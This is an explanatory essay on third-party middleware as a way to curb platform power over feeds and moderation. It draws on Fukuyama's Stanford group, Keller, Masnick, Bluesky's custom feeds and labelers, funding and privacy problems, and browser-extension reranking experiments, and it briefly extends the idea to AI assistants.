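# Third-party middleware as a governance layer for foundation models

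## What is middleware, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In the debate over social media, middleware is software that sits between a user and a large platform and changes what the user sees. The user chooses it, and the platform does not own it. (Programmers have long used the same word for software that connects other programs.) Its advocates want to reduce the power of the few companies that rank and remove posts for most people online under rules that outsiders cannot inspect. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) describes the aim as replacing each platform's single recommender with a marketplace of algorithms. Since the arrival of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, some people have wondered whether a similar layer could sit between users and those assistants.

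Bluesky, a social network with short public posts like Twitter's, already works this way. Anyone can write a feed for it, and any user can switch to that feed inside the ordinary app. Around 72,000 people use a feed called For You, which a developer known as spacecowboy runs from a gaming PC in a living room. The program finds people who like the same posts as you and recommends other posts they like (Willison 2026, *Serving the For You feed*). Spacecowboy calculates in AT Protocol's *Serving the For You feed*, a post on the blog of the open standard beneath Bluesky, that the same machine could serve about 30 times as many users, or 2.1 million. Only about a million people like something on Bluesky on a given day, so in theory this one computer could rank posts for the whole active network. Bluesky is tiny beside Facebook, though, and its designers intended outsiders to build on it.

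For You does curation, which means selecting and ordering posts. Moderation means removing, hiding or labelling posts that somebody judges harmful or unwanted, and Bluesky lets outsiders do some of that too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains that users can search for a labelling service's account, subscribe to it, and switch its filters on or off. Outside services of both kinds depend on an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program uses another, and the API's owner sets its terms.

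### The Stanford diagnosis

The word "middleware" entered the policy debate through a group of scholars whom the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet convened in January 2020 to study Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama led the group, which included Barak Richman, a law professor, Ashish Goel, a professor of management science and engineering, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The group published its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* that November.

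Fukuyama's group started out working on antitrust but soon decided it was the wrong approach, he recalled at an event transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021). Antitrust law deals with economic harm, but the group worried most about power over political speech. Google, Facebook and Twitter had become the main channels for that speech, on a scale Fukuyama compared with the three American broadcast networks of the 1950s and 1960s. A company in that position can amplify some messages and bury others, and its users can rarely tell when it does.

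The group likened this power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us". Fukuyama unpacked the image when ProMarket (2020) interviewed him a few weeks later. Suppose you approve of the way Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, flags Donald Trump's tweets. A conservative media empire might buy Twitter tomorrow and start flagging things in the opposite direction. A democracy wants safeguards that hold whoever the owner is. (Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which made the example look a good deal less hypothetical.)

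This argument is about what an owner could do, so it holds up even if no platform has ever swung an election. Readers who think that advertisers, employees and public anger restrain owners well enough will find it less pressing. Fukuyama also had a complaint that does not depend on bad owners. In Stanford HAI's *Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online* (2021), he said that big private corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what information to amplify or suppress. He was happy for them to keep filtering out child pornography and incitement to terrorism, where few people disagree about the rules, but he objected to their judging political speech.

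### Why neither the state nor the platforms

The group rejected having a U.S. regulator make these decisions instead of the platforms, partly on principle. The First Amendment protects false or hateful speech, short of incitement to violence or crime, and Fukuyama concluded that public policy cannot aim to eliminate it. He also thought content rules were politically hopeless. The Fairness Doctrine once required American broadcasters to cover public issues fairly. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) asked whether a modern version would require balanced coverage of the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, which perhaps a third of Americans believed. He thought Germany or Denmark could regulate content because their citizens agree more and trust their governments more.

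Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, also dismissed breaking up the companies, data portability and privacy law. He expected a break-up to take a decade and then be undone as one of the successors outgrew the rest. Portability would let users carry their data to a rival, but the valuable data are records of clicks and likes, and it is unclear how to turn a like on Twitter into a like on Facebook. Privacy law might help Facebook and Google, which already hold the data a newcomer would need.

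That left the group with middleware, which it defined as any software or service that puts "an editorial layer" between the biggest platforms and their users. Platforms would open their APIs, competing companies would take over curating political content, and each user would choose among those companies.

In 2020 the group had no preference about how much these companies should take over. At one extreme, the middleware company would supply the whole interface and all the ranking, reducing the platform to a "dumb pipe". At the other, it would add labels such as "disputed" to a feed that the platform still ordered. By July 2021 Fukuyama had concluded that only the lighter kind was politically feasible. This was a significant concession, because labels leave the platform's ranking in place, and ranking was much of the power that had alarmed the group. Fukuyama had told ProMarket that labelling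 alone might not be interventionist enough.

Fukuyama did not expect the market to produce middleware without government help. He wanted a statute to open the APIs and give middleware companies a share of advertising revenue, and a new federal agency to oversee both. Unlike content regulation, this plan would have government settle questions of access and money and leave the choice of posts to others. But it still needs a trustworthy government. Fukuyama said in 2020 that the group would have abandoned the idea if Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, had won the 2020 election, because they feared the agency would do the president's bidding.

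The critics who answered Fukuyama in the *Journal of Democracy* were mostly concerned with toxic content rather than platform power. In separate replies, Nathalie Maréchal, Joan Donovan and Robert Faris, and Ramesh Srinivasan and Dipayan Ghosh argued that middleware would not stem hate speech and conspiracy theories, and might spread them further. Fukuyama largely agreed, and expected followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory to get a QAnon filter. He wanted to prevent a dominant platform from pushing such material to tens of millions of people who had not asked for it, or from silencing a political voice without anyone noticing. The dispute is therefore mainly about which danger is worse, and someone who worries more about toxic content than concentrated power has little reason to want middleware.

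### Where the idea came from

Two essays from 2019 had already set out most of the idea of middleware. One was *Who Do You Sue?* by Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who later became Fukuyama's colleague at Stanford. It begins with a small Texas newspaper that was posting the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments. Facebook took down the passage about "merciless Indian Savages". American law gives a publisher in that position little or no remedy, and in some such cases courts have held that the platform has free-speech rights of its own.

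Keller's larger point was that governments make use of platforms' private rules. The European Commission, for example, agreed with Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft that the companies would prohibit hate speech under their own rules. A user whose lawful post is then removed has no clear way to contest the decision, because formally no state made it. If this account is right, there is reason to be wary of shifting decisions between platforms and governments, since each can act through the other.

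Keller sketched several possible remedies, including one she named "magic APIs". Telecoms regulators have sometimes made a dominant company license hard-to-duplicate parts of its network to newcomers. Similarly, Google or Facebook would open up an uncurated version of its service, and competitors would apply their own ranking and removal policies to it. Users might choose a G-rated Twitter from Disney or a partisan YouTube from a political group. Keller called the APIs "magic" because she thought the technology would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to build well, and she doubted whether any of the remedies would do more good than harm. By her 2021 reply to Fukuyama in *The Future of Platform Power*, she had warmed to the idea, calling middleware "a path forward in a neighborhood full of dead ends", though she still listed four problems to solve first.

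Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, reached a similar idea from the history of the internet. His essay *Protocols, Not Platforms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes email as its model. Email runs on protocols, open standards that anyone can build on. A Gmail user who is unhappy with Google can move to another provider and still write to every old contact, which gives Google a reason to treat its users well. Masnick wanted social media to work the same way, with competing filters on top. He did not expect most people to write their own rules. Someone who cares about civil liberties might subscribe to a filter from the American Civil Liberties Union or the EFF, and a party loyalist might subscribe to one from the party.

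In December 2019 Dorsey cited Masnick's essay when he announced that Twitter would hire an independent team, called Bluesky, to explore rebuilding the service as an open protocol, as Masnick (2019) described in *Reason*. The For You feed therefore descends more directly from Masnick's proposal than from Stanford's. Keller's magic APIs and the Stanford plan both leave the platform's owner in place and require it to give outsiders access. Masnick wanted a system with no owner who could withdraw that access, and he pointed out that Twitter had changed its treatment of outside developers many times.

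### What counts as middleware

People have used the word "middleware" for many products, including tools that platforms buy for their own use. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors include Fukuyama and Keller, defines it more narrowly as third-party software that users choose themselves. The software must also be open, so that others can connect to it without undue restrictions, and composable, so that users can mix several providers for different jobs.

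The last condition, that users choose the service themselves, matters most. NewsGuard, Fukuyama's favourite example, rates the credibility of news sources and had covered more than 6,000 of them by 2021. It is middleware when a reader installs its browser extension. NewsGuard has also worked with Microsoft on ratings for Microsoft's search engine, where it is a supplier to the platform. The ratings may be identical, but Microsoft decides whether anyone sees them. A filter that an employer puts on its staff's accounts also fails the test, because the staff did not choose it. One of Fukuyama's own examples fails for the same reason: universities would fund a service that rates the academic credibility of websites and require their students to use it.

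Isaac Brickman's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2025) defines middleware more broadly, as any third-party product that uses a platform's data to offer features the platform does not offer by default. This includes Sprinklr, which helps businesses advertise on social media, and Reports+, which tells users who has blocked them. The broader definition is sensible for mapping the market, but the argument about power depends on the narrower one, because a marketing dashboard gives readers no more say over what they see.

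### From feeds to assistants

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many products use. An AI assistant is a product, such as a chatbot, through which people use a foundation model. The model provider is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. Providers often run assistants too, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, which uses its GPT models. Other firms can build their own assistants on the same models through the provider's API.

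The model provider mostly decides how an AI assistant answers. Its staff select the training data, then train the model further to prefer some answers to others, refuse certain requests and take a certain tone. Whoever builds the assistant adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and may run separate filters that block questions or answers. Users have the least control. Many assistants let them add instructions, such as a request for shorter or blunter replies, but these work only within limits that the companies set and that users usually cannot see in full.

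Extending middleware to AI assistants interests people who accepted the Stanford diagnosis because a few companies again make choices about information on behalf of a great many people, and a new owner or policy could change those choices overnight. An assistant also typically composes a single answer, which gives the reader less to compare than a feed of posts by many authors. Hogg and colleagues raised the extension only in passing, suggesting that much of their discussion might soon apply to AI agents, which take actions for a user as well as answering. Masnick had imagined something similar in 2019, with software "agents" that would scan services for news on a subject and alert their user.

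A children's charity or a medical association might offer a chatbot equivalent of Keller's G-rated Twitter, a layer that checks or rewrites the chatbot's answers before a family reads them. This layer would normally have to access the model through the provider's API, on the provider's terms.

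## How would middleware work on a social platform, and who would pay for it?

In her 2021 reply to Fukuyama, Keller listed four problems that supporters of middleware had to solve: whether outside companies could process a big platform's posts remotely and match its service, how everyone would get paid, who would bear the cost of curation, and what should happen to the private posts of a user's friends who hadn't signed up for the middleware.

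How middleware would work and who would pay for it depend largely on whether the sorting happens on the provider's servers, on the platform's servers, across a set of shared services, or on the user's own device.

### Sending the posts to the provider

In the most direct design, the platform streams every new post to the middleware provider, which stores the posts and decides what its users see. Hogg and colleagues consider a startup that wants to replace the ranking on X (formerly Twitter). They use a web counter's figure of about 500 million posts a day, or roughly 5,800 a second.

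A funded company could probably afford to receive the text of every post on X. In *A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month* (2025), Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold reports that Bluesky's public stream peaked at about 600 events a second on an ordinary day in April 2025, counting likes and follows as well as posts, and used about 30 megabits a second of bandwidth. If a post on X takes up about as much room as one of these events, X's posts would need around 300 megabits a second, or 3 terabytes a day. The server Newbold rented for $34 a month had a connection three times that fast. Likes would add to the load, and on a video service such as YouTube the volume would be orders of magnitude larger.

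Choosing among the posts is harder. Even a program that could score one post in a millionth of a second would need more than eight minutes to score a day's posts, and the user expects a feed in a fraction of a second. Platforms avoid this delay with indexes, which sort posts in advance by topic, popularity and so on, so that the ranking program considers only a short list. The provider would have to build its own indexes and update them constantly, which Hogg and colleagues think is well beyond a very small startup.

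A provider can reduce its workload by covering less of the platform. Adam Wiggins, who built a Bluesky feed for personal use, stores only posts and interactions from within a network of followed accounts, which came to about 35,000 posts in the first month. But readers can't use a feed like this to discover people outside that network.

If the middleware provider received the full stream of posts, it could show a user any post on the platform. But the platform would have to allow continuous bulk access, and the provider would hold a copy of everything, including posts that people on a network like Facebook meant only for friends.

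### Running the provider's code at the platform

The platform could instead run the provider's program on its own servers, an idea the technologist Stephen Wolfram proposed to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in 2019. The provider would upload its ranking code to a sealed-off area of those servers, where the code would use the platform's indexes to choose from every post and return an ordered list. This removes most of the startup cost, and the provider's staff never see anybody's data.

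Middleware would require a platform to rent out computing power, storage and custom indexes to its own competitors. Hogg and colleagues compare this arrangement to Amazon Web Services and doubt that any platform would build it without a share of the profits or a legal order.

A provider that never saw user data would also find it harder to test changes to its product. Spacecowboy, who runs the For You feed, keeps a 200-gigabyte log of which posts the feed has shown and how people responded. In April 2026 the developer finished a test of more than a month comparing two versions of the feed, and found that users of the new one pressed "show less like this" less often. Without user data, a provider would need the platform to run such tests and report the results honestly. Users would also have to trust the platform to run the provider's code as written.

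### Sharing the heavy work

Bluesky splits a social network into separate services that different organisations can run, so a small provider does not have to do everything. Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, most of whom worked at Bluesky, describe the parts in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024).

Suppose a user posts a photo. The post goes into the user's repository, a public record of that person's posts, likes and follows, which is stored on a personal data server. Most people use one of Bluesky's servers, but users can run their own, even on a Raspberry Pi at home. A relay collects updates from all the data servers and merges them into one public stream, called the firehose. Another service, the App View, reads the firehose, counts likes, gathers replies into threads and works out who follows whom.

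The relay and the App View are supposed to be mostly neutral. Judgements about content come from feed generators, which select posts, and labelers, which tag them. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the feed generator a request with a token that identifies the user. The generator replies with an ordered list of post identifiers. Bluesky turns these into full posts, drops any that authors have deleted or moderators have removed, and displays the rest. Greenwood and Garg (2026), who run a feed of posts about academic papers, explain in *Paper Skygest* that the list can include any post on the network, whether or not the user follows its author.

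A labeler is an ordinary account with an extra entry in its identity record. It reads the firehose and publishes its labels as another public stream, as *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes. Subscribers can combine several labelers and choose whether each kind of label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. Bluesky calls this "stackable" moderation because the labels sit on top of the company's own rules, which still apply.

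The shared parts have become cheaper. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, keeping a live copy of every repository cost $153 a month, not counting the computing needed to index it. Newbold could run a relay for $34 because relays no longer have to store the whole network, a change that Bluesky's *Relay Updates for Sync v1.1* (2025) explains. The App View is a bigger job, but a feed's builder can leave it to Bluesky. The For You feed costs about $30 a month to run, including $20 for electricity, and renting a similar server would cost $245.

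Labour is the larger expense. Greenwood and Garg built a first version of their feed in less than two days, but it took several seconds to respond and could serve only a few people at a time. They needed several months to build one that responds in about 50 milliseconds. Computing recommendations takes more than six seconds for three-quarters of their users, so the system does this in advance and stores the results.

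Bluesky has to permit all this, and it does so by design. The data are public, and the app offers outside feeds alongside its own. Outside feeds still don't compete on equal terms. Kleppmann and colleagues' statement that the company has no privileged access is true of public records such as posts and likes, but clicks and views are not public. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026), one developer of a popular feed-building tool said that Bluesky's own Discover feed had an advantage because it could collect them. In October 2025 Bluesky began telling feed builders how users interact with posts inside their feeds, which narrows the gap.

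Keller's question about feasibility has an encouraging answer for a network with about a million daily active users. Nobody has shown that middleware is feasible at the scale of X or Facebook, where the shared indexes would cost far more and somebody would have to run them.

### Rearranging posts on the user's device

A browser extension needs the least cooperation from the platform. The platform sends its usual batch of posts, and software in the user's browser reorders, hides or labels them before they appear. Ashish Goel of the Stanford group demonstrated one for Twitter in 2021, which Reisman (2021) describes in *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society*. The user picked a labelling service, and its labels appeared above the tweets. A mild service might label a claim unverified, while a stricter one might label it misleading and hide the text behind a button.

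When middleware runs as a browser extension, posts can stay on the user's device unless the extension sends them elsewhere for analysis. Running costs are small, and the platform does not have to open an API, although it can still object or redesign its pages. Researchers already use such extensions to test ranking ideas without the platforms' permission.

If the platform picks 30 posts out of 500 million, a browser extension can reorder only those 30. It is therefore better at demoting posts than promoting them, since the platform may never have sent the posts that deserved to rise. The extension could add posts from elsewhere, but it would need a source for them, which raises the problem of access again. This makes extensions useful against harassment and spam, but they do much less about the danger that most worried Fukuyama's group, a platform that quietly buries a political voice, because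 the buried posts never reach the browser.

### Who pays

Cheap servers do not settle how middleware would be funded. In 2021 Fukuyama noted that NewsGuard seemed to be the only middleware judging accuracy, and told Stanford HAI that perhaps consumers did not want such products enough to support a business. Bluesky has since provided some real figures, though they are small.

Advertising is the obvious source of money. Graze, a company whose tools let people build Bluesky feeds without writing code, sells ads inside them. MediaPost reported a price of $1 per 1,000 views across 200 feeds, and Graze passes 70% of the money to the feed's operator. An operator therefore earns 70 cents per 1,000 views and needs about 43,000 views a month to cover a $30 bill. For You could reach that in under an hour if every request carried an ad. Actual earnings appear to be much lower, enough to pay for a server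 many times over but not for an employee. The operator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds told Zhou and colleagues that ads had brought in $2,000 to $3,000 over a year, about half of which the operator gave to projects supporting the protocol.

Advertising also rewards a provider for attracting large audiences and keeping them scrolling, which is much of what critics dislike about the platforms. Bluesky weakens the incentive a little because users can leave a feed with one tap. Another creator pointed out that anyone can copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without ads.

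On a dominant platform, the provider would more likely take a share of the platform's revenue, either by negotiation or under the kind of statute Fukuyama wanted. Cable television channels and video creators already earn money this way. If the share depends on ad views, a provider that helps people spend less time on Facebook reduces its own income. A fixed sum per subscriber would avoid this, though the platform would then be paying for a service that costs it money.

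Subscriptions tie the provider most closely to the user, and they favour people who have a pressing problem and can afford to solve it. Block Party, which filtered harassment on Twitter, offered free and paid versions until it lost access to the API. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced features and inserts a notice promoting itself after every 100 posts in a feed. Some feed creators ask their readers for donations to cover the fee. Providers could also charge a very small amount per use, but people dislike watching the charges add up.

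Grants can pay for things that no customer would buy. They supported Gobo, an experimental tool from the University of Massachusetts Amherst for filtering several networks at once. But grants run out, and funders steer projects towards whatever they currently care about. One developer whose tool hosts thousands of Bluesky feeds received $1,000 from Bluesky, which covered a couple of months of costs.

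That leaves volunteers, who keep most of Bluesky's feeds going. Spacecowboy has turned down offers of money and wants For You to remain a hobby. Volunteers can ignore growth, but nothing obliges them to continue, and a popular feed can run up server bills they can't afford. The developer with the $1,000 grant also had about 150 donors, whose money covered most of the server costs until Bluesky grew around the U.S. elections. In March 2026 the builder of SkyFeed, which hosted more Bluesky feeds than any other service, said it was struggling. Within weeks, Graze and its direct competitors, SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator, jointly appealed for support.

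None of these funding models has yet supported middleware at the scale its advocates hoped for, and each might also corrupt providers in its own way.

### The cost of curation

Ranking can be cheap because users judge the posts, so For You needs no editors. Moderation is more expensive. Keller pointed out that Facebook uses tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages, along with expensive automated tools, and that no collection of small providers could match this.

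Her partial solution was to separate facts from judgements. When a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, every provider needs to know what the lyrics mean, but they don't all need to pay a translator. The same goes for the slang of Kurdish militants or the political meaning of shirt colours in Thailand. Somebody could record this information once in a shared database, and each provider could then decide whether to remove, label or promote a post.

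Keller saw problems with this database as well. Facts and judgements are hard to separate, because an entry explaining that a hand gesture is a far-right signal largely settles the moderator's decision. The database would never be finished. And if the big platforms supplied most of the entries, small providers would end up repeating the big platforms' opinions.

Language models have made part of this cheaper since she wrote, because they can translate a song or explain a slang term for very little. But uniformity remains a worry. If most providers use the same two or three models to interpret posts, their judgements may be much alike.

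A similar scheme failed in the early 2000s, when the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web through curators they trusted. A user might block sites on her church's list, or block sexual material in general while allowing health information that Planned Parenthood had approved. The curators never appeared. The work was hard and thankless, and the scheme gave them no way to earn money from it. Bluesky's volunteers show that some people will do such work unpaid, but volunteers choose the tasks that interest them, and much of moderation is dull.

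### A friend's private posts

Suppose Keller wants a middleware company to organise her Facebook feed. She can let it read her own posts. In her example, though, her cousin shares breastfeeding pictures with a short list of friends, and comments on one of Keller's private posts that Covid vaccines are a hoax. The cousin agreed only to let certain people see these things, and Keller cannot agree on her behalf to let a company see them.

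In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data about the friends of people who had used an app. A rule that one person's consent is enough to share their friends' data would make that sort of collection legal.

Fukuyama argued that providers should not see friends' private posts at all. That protects friends' privacy but leaves the provider with little content to work with. Keller cited data in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom posted publicly. A provider might therefore miss posts from more than 80% of a user's friends, though Keller warned that good figures are scarce. On Twitter, about 13% of posts were private, so the loss would be much smaller.

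Asking every friend for consent would overwhelm people with requests from companies they had never heard of. Letting friends sue afterwards would not get their pictures back. Facebook could vet the providers, but it would then be policing its own competitors.

Privacy was one reason Fukuyama and Goel narrowed their plan in 2021. In the narrower version, each provider sends its ratings to the platform, which applies them for users who have chosen that provider. This works well for a service like NewsGuard, because Facebook could attach a rating to any post that links to a news site, including the cousin's post, without telling NewsGuard that the post exists. But it doesn't cover claims that the cousin makes in her own words.

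*How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy* (Reisman, 2023) proposes two layers of middleware. A few large, accredited "data intermediaries" would hold the sensitive data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests, and many small filtering services would sit on top of them. A filtering service could get access to some of the data for a limited time and purpose. Better, it could send its algorithm to the intermediary, which would run it and return only the rankings. This is similar to the hosted-code design, except that the intermediary controls the computer instead of the platform.

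The proposal relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. On this view, the cousin has little reason to object if a trustworthy custodian sorts her post for someone she had already allowed to read it. On a stricter view, she should decide who holds her pictures, even if the custodian is accredited.

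Reisman's scheme also covers data that Keller thought made the problem harder. Spotting spam often depends on patterns of connection between accounts, which reveal things about people who never chose the service. A small filter could use these patterns through the intermediary without seeing them. But somebody has to decide whom to accredit, and a handful of companies holding private messages from several platforms would be an attractive target for hackers and governments. Experience with Bluesky doesn't show whether the benefits justify these risks, because its feed builders have never had to handle other people's private data. Posts, likes, follows and blocks there are public, and direct messages run through a separate service that the company controls.

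## What happened where middleware was tried?

Most of the evidence about how people use middleware comes from Bluesky. For a study published in September 2026, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators of Bluesky's custom feeds and two developers of feed-building tools, and in January 2026 they collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. Nineteen of the 24 creators ran a feed with at least 100 likes, which only about 1.5% of all feeds have. The interviews are therefore a better guide to creators who succeeded than to those who gave up.

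### The people who build feeds

Four of the 24 feed operators saw their feed as a way to deliver posts. They wrote a rule for choosing posts, checked that it worked and left it alone. The other 20 ran theirs more like communities, welcoming newcomers and dealing with spam and quarrels. One compared the job to that of a librarian who keeps the noise down and makes sure people pick up their rubbish. Another had sent thousands of messages explaining to fans of a video game how feeds worked, and admitted that nobody could keep that up.

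A Bluesky feed is easy to build if its rule is simple. All but one of the 24 creators relied at least partly on matching keywords or hashtags, and 21 used an outside tool such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator, because Bluesky's own app has no feed-building tool. Some admitted that they did not fully understand the matching rules they had written and avoided changing them. When spammers learned which hashtags a feed collected, creators added blocklists or switched to a list of approved accounts. Only three had written their own software. One did so because no existing tool could combine the feed's ranking, video and membership rules, and said that the feed had to serve a million people at once during major events.

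Many custom feeds on Bluesky depend on a few small tools. SkyFeed alone hosted 85% of the platform's custom feeds in 2024, so the money troubles its builder described in March 2026 put many feeds at risk.

Money is only one reason feeds lapse. Readers cannot send messages through a feed, and creators told Zhou and colleagues that they rarely heard from anyone. Those who measured success by growth tended to lose interest when growth stopped. One said that starting a feed had been exciting but continuing without visible progress was hard. Another complained that nobody from Bluesky had ever made contact or offered help.

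The wider data contain many feeds that look neglected. About a quarter had no posts. In two-thirds, the creator had written none of the most recent posts (the researchers looked at up to 500 per feed). Where the creator did take part, posts drew a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. This fits the idea that feeds need upkeep, but creators may also be more likely to post in feeds that are already lively.

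### How many people use them

Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned or opened a feed, so researchers count the users who have liked one. In *Bluesky: Network Topology, Polarization, and Algorithmic Curation*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that 139,033 of about 5 million users (2.8%) had liked at least one feed. By January 2026, the feeds that Zhou and colleagues collected had 1.32 million likes in total, and the network had at least 33 million accounts. Their paper presents the 1.32 million as a count of people, but it equals the sum of likes across feeds, which counts a person once for every feed they like. Fewer than 4% of accounts had therefore liked any feed.

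The likes are also unevenly spread. About 44% of feeds had none, and the median among the rest was three. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

These figures probably understate use among active Bluesky users. Many readers never click "like" on the feeds they read, and of the roughly 40 million users that Greenwood and Garg report for October 2025, only about a million were active on a given day. If all 72,000 users of the For You feed were active every day, they would be about 7% of that million. The most impressive single case is Blacksky, which began as a feed for Black users and grew into a community with its own moderation standards. Its website quotes a Bloomberg report that it has 350,000 monthly visitors.

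Still, Bluesky was built with outside feeds in mind, so it is probably about as favourable a setting as middleware will get. Seven of the creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed blamed Bluesky for the low numbers, saying new users don't learn that custom feeds exist. One said the app's list of suggested feeds had hardly changed in two years and was entirely in English, with many feeds about the United States. Nobody has tested how much it would help to promote custom feeds better, so we can't tell how many people don't want a choice and how many don't know they have one.

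Even a rough count of how many people use outside moderation labels is impossible because Bluesky keeps subscriptions to labelers private. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* points out that outside labelers have limited reach because users must subscribe to them. It also describes special labelers that Bluesky runs for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national rules. Users who connect from those countries cannot change the settings for these labelers.

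Blocks on Bluesky are public. Some users block accounts one at a time, and others subscribe to a blocklist that someone else maintains, which is a simple kind of moderation middleware. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) found that community blocking far exceeds the platform's official moderation and affects the visibility of more than 90% of content, according to a summary from Queen Mary University of London. Each block hides an account from only one person, so the percentage measures how common blocking is, and most of this content remains visible to most people. The finding suggests that users will make their own moderation decisions, or adopt other people's, when the tool is simple and solves a problem they already have.

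### Block Party and Gobo

Block Party made it easier to block harassers on Twitter. Its founder, Tracy Chou, is a software engineer who received a lot of abuse for campaigning about the shortage of women in her profession. Twitter let her block a man who sent a death threat, but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted it. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) describes how Block Party did this in one step and also gave users access to lists of known harassers. Its paid version suggests that at least some people were willing to pay for this.

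Block Party needed Twitter's API to block accounts. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he raised API prices sharply, and Block Party had to give up the feature it was built around. It now scans people's settings on several platforms and recommends safer options, a much smaller job but one that depends less on any one platform's cooperation.

Zuckerman and Brickman think that almost everyone except the harassers gained from the original product, including Twitter and its advertisers, who don't want their brands to appear next to abuse. They leave out people whom many strangers blocked because they had carelessly liked an offensive tweet or been put on a list of harassers by mistake. But each subscriber had chosen those blocks, and everyone else could still see the blocked people's posts.

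Ethan Zuckerman's lab built Gobo, the experimental tool for filtering several social networks at once. An early version, released while the lab was at MIT, also told users why each post had appeared in their feed. Within a month, Facebook had added a similar explanation. Zuckerman and Brickman, who call middleware "a feature request with teeth", think it very unlikely that Facebook copied them, but suggest that seeing the feature at work may have settled an argument inside the company.

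One coincidence of timing is weak evidence for that idea, and Block Party is evidence against it. Twitter could see that some of its users wanted mass blocking, but Zuckerman and Brickman report that it did the opposite of adopting the feature.

### Reordering feeds without permission

Platforms seldom let outsiders test changes to their ranking, so some researchers use browser extensions instead. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension to study whether hostile political posts on X make people dislike the other party more.

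The researchers recruited Americans who used X and identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 of them completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. When a participant opened the main feed, the researchers' browser extension sent the posts to their server, where a large language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of other people. A post that showed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

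Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to at least three years of the long rise in partisan dislike in the United States, which makes a two-point shift sound larger than it is. The estimates are also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey.

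The study is more convincing as a demonstration of the technology. The extension added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed, and 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X or in likes and reposts. But an extension has access only to the posts that X sends, so they had to take the additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

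Stanford University (2025), where the study began, said such tools might one day let people control their own social media algorithms. The experiment did not test that, because the researchers chose the ranking and participants did not know what it was.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with the same method. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, took three of the entries and added two of their own. Their extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X together from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

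Two of the five algorithms moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value and the other with posts that broke political stereotypes. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

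Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people cooled towards their own side. The main index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect even by the standards of this research. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

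The effect on use was mixed. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that a platform's own ranking isn't always the one that best holds people's attention.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension could not reach phones and people who post would adapt to the new incentives. That is plausible, but it applies to platforms changing their own defaults. Middleware that runs as a browser extension would have the same trouble reaching phones. It also might not be very independent, since two of the five algorithms used a Google service to score posts and another used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

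Simpler changes to feeds have had no measurable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues list experiments with Meta in which researchers gave users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, and none of these changed political attitudes. A 2026 study that switched X users between the chronological and algorithmic feeds found no change in dislike of the other party. Turning off the platform's algorithm probably does little on its own to reduce polarisation.

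### Is user control an illusion?

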